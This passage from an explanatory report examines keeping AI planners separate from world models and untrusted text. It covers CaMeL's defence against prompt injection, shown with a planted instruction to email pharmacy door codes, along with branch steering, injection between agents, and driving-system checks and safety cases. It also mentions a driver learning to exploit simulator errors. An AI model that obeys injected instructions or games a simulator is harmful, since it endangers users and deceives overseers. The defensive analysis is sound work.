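Imgrund and colleagues think better training could correct some of the errors. Others are fundamental, because a model can't work out the real machine's state from a command alone, and no method can predict how long every program will run. Both models resisted instructions hidden in a program's text surprisingly well, and Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted the right output in 96% of such cases. Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating the world model as untrusted, like the agent, and setting firm limits on what the real system will run. Because the world model needs these limits, a safety case can't rely on it alone.

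### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document for an agent to read and obey. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, defends against this with ordinary code. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) quotes a description of CaMeL as abandoning "the failed strategy of having AI models police themselves". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, traces the original system to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison for using two language models, and to older security research, including Goguen and Meseguer's work on non-interference.

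Suppose a hospital asks an agent to read the porters' messages and send the ward manager a list of blocked corridors. CaMeL works in four steps:

1. A *planning model* sees the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts the blocked corridors and sends the list to the manager.
2. A conventional interpreter, which contains no AI, runs the program line by line.
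3. When the program needs something from the messages, the interpreter passes them to a *quarantined model*, which can read text but has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against written policies.

If one of the messages contains an instruction to email the pharmacy's door codes to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model might follow it, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no line for sending door codes. At worst, the message can put something false in the list. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data may affect which of the planned branches the program takes but can't add a new one. The guarantee depends only on the interpreter and on the planning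 model having received nothing untrusted, so it doesn't require either model to behave well.

### What the protection costs

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an early version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran teams of agents on a set of professional tasks and found that applying CaMeL to each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a separate test with attacks, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, which may mean only that the attacks were weak.

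The drawbacks are greater for agents that work by looking at a screen, because the planning model has to write the whole program before it has seen anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got this to work by having the model plan for many possible screens. An average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. The protected system kept up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance when a task counted as done if any of five plans succeeded. With one plan per task, the figure was 28%.

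It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a related system, FIDES, as losing only a modest amount of usefulness. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to the same work, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because it calls the planning model again at every step.

Control-flow integrity also leaves several problems unsolved. False information on a screen can send the program down a harmful branch that the planning model wrote for another situation. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, and neither of the two defences they tried stopped it reliably. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, that secrets can leak through side effects such as timing, and that someone must write and maintain a policy for every tool. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer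 Agents* (2026) adds that the labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as plain text, and instead proposes checking programs before they run.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a less obvious gap, which appears when one protected agent calls another. The first agent may put text from an untrusted source into its request. The second agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the text as an instruction. The system as a whole then lacks the guarantee that each agent still has individually. They prove that this can happen in any such team whose tools return untrusted data, provided that users can ask for ordinary combinations of tool calls. Their fix is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which the interpreter keeps apart. This stopped all the attacks in their test and lowered completion by another 3.2 points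 on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

### What carries over to a world model

CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data but leaves planning and prediction in the same model. That model has to predict what each tool will return and what might appear on the screen, so it relies on its own knowledge of the world more than an ordinary agent does. The interpreter doesn't predict anything. It can establish that a list of blocked corridors came from the porters' messages, but not whether the corridors are blocked.

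CaMeL's way of enforcing a boundary could still be useful between a planner and a world model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists CaMeL among several systems that control how data may influence later steps once an agent has access to it. Such an interpreter could label the delivery robot's objective and anything computed from it, and refuse to put those values into a query to the world model. It could allow the world model to return only a number and give it no tools. It could also send every action through the check, which would support the sole channel premise. For these properties, engineers would then have to trust a few thousand lines of code rather than the good behaviour of two neural networks.

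Gaps would remain. The world model has to receive the proposed action, and the action's details can reveal the goal. The labels would have to follow the data through every component, or the boundary could fail in the way Peters-Gill and colleagues found. Labels also can't remove a bias that the world model acquired in training. And the interpreter wouldn't have stopped the agent with the kettle from pouring, because the predictor would still have put the risk at 0.45 and the gate would still have allowed the action.

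## What has industry done with the separation?

The self-driving car industry has worked with separate planners and world models for longer than any other. Most of its companies now train the two together because they believe cars drive better that way. Some of them keep a separation in a different place, using a separate program to check the path that the jointly trained system proposes. Developers of general AI mostly use one model for everything.

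### A chain of modules

Engineers built the software for early self-driving cars as a chain of four stages. *Perception* turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. *Prediction* gives each object one or more likely paths. *Planning* chooses a path for the car, and *control* turns that path into steering and braking. Perception and prediction together make up the world model. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) describes a typical design in which both were learned networks, while planning still followed hand-written rules.

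This suited safety arguments because engineers could test each component separately. If a recording contains 50 pedestrians, the perception system should list 50, and engineers can compare each predicted path with the one the pedestrian took. A rule-based planner also sends no training signal back to the forecasting model, so the goal independence premise holds almost automatically.

But a good test score for one module doesn't guarantee a safe car. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that a predictor trained to predict likely paths may concentrate on road users who are easy to predict and neglect rare behaviour such as jaywalking. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 crosses away from a crosswalk, a predictor that never predicts this is still right for 99.9% of pedestrians.

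The chain also tends to forecast what other drivers will do before it plans the car's own action. A driver in the next lane may brake to let the car in, but only if the car starts to move over. A forecast that ignores the car's action shows no gap, so the car waits.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed second by second what the car's software had done.

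Uber's perception module labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction module then predicted the object's path from its label and its *tracking history*, the record of where it had been. Whenever the label changed, the prediction module stopped using the object's earlier history. It also predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
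|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

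The sensors had followed her the whole time. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she was roughly 10 feet further on, entering the lane next to the car's. A straight line through those two positions would have correctly predicted that she would reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that it could have stopped if hard braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds.

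The discarded history was one fault among several. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could not account for pedestrians jaywalking. When it detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it would not brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and that operator was streaming a television show.

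Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Designers usually restrict an interface to keep unwanted information out, but in Tempe the interface lost information the car needed, because its designers had chosen to treat an object with a new label as a new object. The car's goals had not affected the forecasts, so goal independence held, but coverage failed. Investigators could still read every label and predicted path, which let them trace the fault to a single design decision. Learned vectors might have preserved the pedestrian's movement, but an error in them would have been much harder to find.

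### Training the chain as one

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, argues for abandoning the chain of perception, prediction and planning partly because the interface between them is "ill-defined", as he puts it in a post reproduced on the blog qwagrox. Engineers have to decide in advance what the planner will need to know, and they will leave something out.

Researchers found a way to keep the modules without writing the messages between them by hand. UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), has separate modules for tracking objects, predicting their motion, forecasting which areas they will occupy, and planning. The modules exchange learned vectors. The Signal Path's *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines* classes UniAD as modular end-to-end because gradients flow through all the modules. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*,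 a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), gives joint optimization as the main advantage of end-to-end systems, since it lets perception learn the features that planning needs.

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, 2024) credits such systems with the best motion planning of their time and with better safety and interpretability, and adds that nobody knew which arrangement of modules was best. These systems are interpretable to the extent that engineers can still display the tracked objects and predicted paths. But a joint training signal can distort those predictions, as it did when it raised the delivery robot's forecast from 0.7 to 0.9.

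Tesla replaced its older code with a single network. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", Tesla's Elluswamy wrote, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He argues that a car constantly makes small value judgments, such as whether to cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and that it can learn these judgments from human drivers more easily than engineers can code them.

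The British company Wayve began with a similar idea in 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, also gives a commercial reason for it in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Building a separate network for each application would overload the company, he says, so it spreads its costs over "one large intelligence".

How much joint training biases the forecasts depends on the training objective. Rewarding a network for quick trips is more likely to make it predict emptier roads than there are than training it to copy human drivers, who were responding to real traffic. Companies increasingly use both kinds of training, so the lower risk from copying offers limited reassurance.

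### Waymo's mixed interface

Waymo has moved most of the way to joint training, despite its reputation for the older approach. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design with three large parts. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a *World Decoder*, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

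The parts of Waymo's system pass learned vectors to each other, and training signals flow back through all of them. The system also produces *structured outputs*, readable descriptions of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says the vectors are needed because nobody can list a set of variables that is enough for good driving.

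Waymo's planner and its world model have little separation in any of the four senses. Prediction and planning are different tasks, but the same decoder does both. Training isn't separate either, and the vectors barely limit what information can pass through the interface. Engineers can use the structured outputs to check whether the encoder found every object in a scene, but not to establish what the decoder used, because it also receives vectors that nobody can read.

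Waymo draws a firmer boundary after the planner. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement "non-negotiable".

The value of the check depends on how independent it is of the planner. The layer uses AI, and according to the 2025 description, the World Decoder produces both paths and the signals for validating them. If the layer gets its information about pedestrians only from the planner's encoder, both will miss any pedestrian the encoder misses. Waymo has not explained how much the layer and the planner share.

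The same question arises in the learned simulator where Waymo trains and tests its driver. A learned *Critic* looks for bad driving, partly to keep the driver from "grading its own homework". But the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model. Waymo adapts that model to each job, then trains smaller models to imitate the adapted versions. The three may therefore share errors, and reinforcement learning in the simulator can teach the driver to exploit the simulator's errors. Waymo's main protection is data from real traffic. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, and an unrealistic simulation should eventually conflict with what they record.

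### Mobileye's rules outside the planner

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, relies on a check that involves no learning. A planner may propose any manoeuvre, including one that a neural network has learned, but the car may carry it out only if it satisfies a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Mobileye's founder Amnon Shashua and his colleagues Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shaked Shammah published the rules in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

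The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, and the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

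Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap falls below that, the car behind has to brake. It doesn't need to predict the front driver's intentions, because the formula assumes the front car brakes as hard as the designers consider reasonable.

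The rule is a small, hand-written world model of the kind Ammann recommends for guarantees, and nothing the planner learns can change it. But errors in perception still affect it. Uber's software reported a stationary object in the next lane for much of the approach in Tempe, and applying a rule to that report would probably have revealed no problem until late. The rules also aim only to keep the car from *causing* a crash, not to prevent every crash. If the car in front brakes harder than B, the assumed maximum, the cars may collide even though the one behind obeyed the formula.

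According to *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), a discussion on an investors' forum, Mobileye has rebuilt some of its modules with end-to-end AI but kept ordinary code between them, where engineers can still insert restrictions.

### What the driving safety cases rest on

Tesla has published unusually detailed evidence because it wants European approval for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its *Article 39* dossier lists five studies as the "overall safety case". They cover the distance driven, warning signs such as emergency braking, collision rates, tests by Tesla's engineers in Europe, and repeated trips along fixed routes. None of the studies is about how the network divides prediction from planning. Tesla argues that a network which continuously optimizes its path doesn't fit regulations written for systems that follow fixed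 rules.

The collision study compares cars using the system with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system on, depending on the type of road. But drivers choose when to switch it on, and Tesla concedes that it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The results also come from cars with a human supervisor, who is there to brake if the network plans a bad path.

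The European tests covered about 793,000 miles with no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. This is not conclusive, because a system that crashed once every 264,000 miles on average would still have a 5% chance of going that far without a crash. Death rates are even harder to establish, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. At that rate, even Waymo's 200 million miles would be expected to include only two or three deaths.

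The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for the Netherlands after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that RDW audited how Tesla collected its data and did more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also says that the system is at least as safe as others of its kind because the driver is continuously monitored. After a postponement reported by Reuters in *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), other EU countries may vote on approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

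Critics dispute Tesla's statistics. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman dismissed the company's 2025 figures for North America as "marketing puffery". One difficulty is the comparison with the average American driver, because Tesla had no directly comparable national figures for highways and other roads and estimated them by applying the pattern of collisions in its own fleet.

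Tesla's robotaxis, which are meant to run without a driver, have a weaker record. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. An average driver would have had two to four over the same distance. Differences in what counts as a crash could explain part of that gap, but the figures don't support applying the results for supervised cars to unsupervised ones.

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, based on over 100 million driverless miles. Before releasing new software, it considers this record together with simulation, the onboard check and expert judgment.

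| Company | Main evidence | What can stop a bad path | Is separation a premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (supervised) | Mileage, collision rates, route tests | The human driver | No |
| Waymo | Driverless mileage, simulation, the Critic | A separate onboard layer | Yes, between the driver and the check, but not between planner and world model |
| Mobileye | Formal rules for safe distances and right of way | The rules | Yes, between the planner and the rules |

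Wayve is harder to classify. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram of its network but could find no details of what it does.

### General AI went to single models

In 2019 Drexler expected advanced AI to develop as many services with bounded jobs. Companies do sell AI as a service and build specialized products, but many of those products usually run on the same general model, which predicts, plans and acts. The programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. To do this, the model had to plan the program, predict how its code would behave, and write it.

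Kendall's remark about costs helps explain the outcome. Once a company has paid to train a large model, using it for another job costs little, while a separate network for each job needs its own data, training and maintenance. Waymo found the same with what it now calls the "modular spaghetti" of its older system, which had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights.

Waymo's design partly fits Drexler's picture. Its driver, simulator and Critic are three services with bounded jobs, and each can improve on its own schedule. But all three derive from one model, so they lack the separate histories that Drexler lists as an obstacle to collusion.

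### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the main public attempt to build davidad's gatekeeper design, also changed direction. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million grant to a nonprofit that would have developed the necessary machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore saw much less value in a dedicated team, because many of the abilities it was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default". He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

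ARIA moved the money to mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, repeats the point about faster progress and adds a political reason. The original programme aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Timely international agreement has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

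The first reason concerns who needs to pay for the machine learning, and the second whether governments will require the result, so neither shows that the separation fails. ARIA still relies on a boundary between an untrusted producer and a trusted checker. AI agents write both the software and a proof that it has certain properties, and a small program checks the proof.

The change does make the coverage premise easier to satisfy. For a firewall, which davidad suggested as a first demonstration, the world model consists mainly of the rules of a programming language and a description of the computer. People designed and wrote down both, whereas nobody has such a description of a hospital. An attacker may still exploit something the description leaves out, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a separate team will attack each verified system to check for such gaps.

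Ammann's thesis still lists electricity grids and transport among later applications, with a guarantee on the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But the programme, which ends in late 2027, no longer expects to achieve a mandatory gatekeeper between powerful AI and the world by then.

### World models as separate products

General models are taking over both planning and world modeling, but other companies have begun to build world models as separate products. LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models along the lines of his 2022 design and describes its intended systems as controllable and safe. Of the commercial efforts, it comes closest to the separation that the safety proposals require.

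Qwen-AgentWorld, which simulates software environments, serves mainly to make agents more capable. Agents can practice in it at low cost, and an agent that can predict the result of a command should choose better commands. In some tests the simulator predicted success too often, which is a reason not to treat it as a safety device merely because it is a separate model.

Car companies claim that their learned simulators improve safety by helping them test their driving systems. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for simulated traffic, and called simulation one of three pillars of safe AI. Tesla has a neural simulator for testing new versions of its network. Engineers can use such simulators to see how a driving system responds to a car going the wrong way before it meets one on a real road. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the world model constrains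 each action as the system chooses it.

Simulated traffic is more useful for testing if it reacts to the car being tested. Waymo points out that in a replay of recorded traffic, other cars behave the same way whatever its own car does. In its newer simulations they respond, so the simulator can predict what would happen if the car took a certain action, which is the prediction a planner needs. This also introduces a source of error that a replay doesn't have, because the simulated responses can be wrong.

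Zou notes a further obstacle to using such models in a safety case. The perception system, planner, simulator and runtime monitor may rest on different assumptions about uncertainty and the conditions in which the system can operate. A test in the simulator supports a claim about the car only if somebody has shown that these assumptions agree. A company that buys a good world model from another still has to show this, and buying the model may add to the work.

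### Would a separated system fall behind?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives the standard argument that competition works against separation. A *tool AI* only answers questions or makes recommendations, and people decide what to do. Gwern argues that AI systems that act will outcompete tool AIs for two reasons. First, waiting for a person takes time and costs money. Second, choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, so it learns more than a system that passively receives data.

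Evidence from driving supports both reasons. The NTSB reviewed decades of research and concluded that people are very poor at supervising machines and get worse as the machines improve. The operator in Tempe had looked away from the road for long periods before the crash. Companies can therefore pay someone to supervise a system and still not prevent a failure, which gives them a strong motive to remove the human check. As for learning, Waymo once relied on data from human drivers, but most of its mileage now comes from its own cars, in situations that their own choices led to. Chu and colleagues make the more general point that experience gathered by an agent makes a world model more accurate where decisions depend on it.

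But an agent doesn't need one network that does everything. Waymo's car is an agent, and it has a separate check on its paths. Drexler replied similarly to arguments like Gwern's, holding that competition gives organizations little reason to hand over their strategic decisions, because AI systems can quickly offer people several excellent options and then carry out the one they choose. His argument is convincing for a decision about where to build a hospital, but much less so for one that a car must make in half a second.

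The effect of separation on performance depends on which kind a company keeps. In driving, joint training clearly performs better. Understanding AI reports that EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Gemini, could handle complex scenes much better than a traditional modular system, and nearly every company has moved toward joint training. Outside driving, the evidence is mixed. Separate training seriously harmed the JANUS guard's performance but had little effect on Dreamer 4's.

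A pure end-to-end system seems to have disadvantages too. EMMA was slow and poor at judging where objects were. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios calls Waymo's lead in robotaxis commanding, so using modules and an independent check has not prevented the company from competing.

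Waymo's record is limited evidence for modularity, because Waymo also has more sensors than Tesla, detailed maps and a head start of many years, any of which might explain its results. Its success does show that a company can check a planner from outside and still compete. But Waymo trains its modules jointly, so its success can't show that a planner and world model trained separately would perform as well.

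For software agents, a boundary seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. CaMeL lowered completion by less for the two strongest models than on average. If that pattern continues, companies would face less competitive pressure to avoid such boundaries than they do today. But even the smaller loss is enough to send a customer to a rival that leaves the boundary out.

A rule that bound every company would remove that disadvantage, so the fading prospect of agreement on gatekeepers matters commercially as well as politically. Waymo is urging the self-driving industry and regulators to adopt stricter standards. Axios observes that those standards would also favour Waymo, since its rivals have far fewer driverless miles and would have to build checks that Waymo already has.
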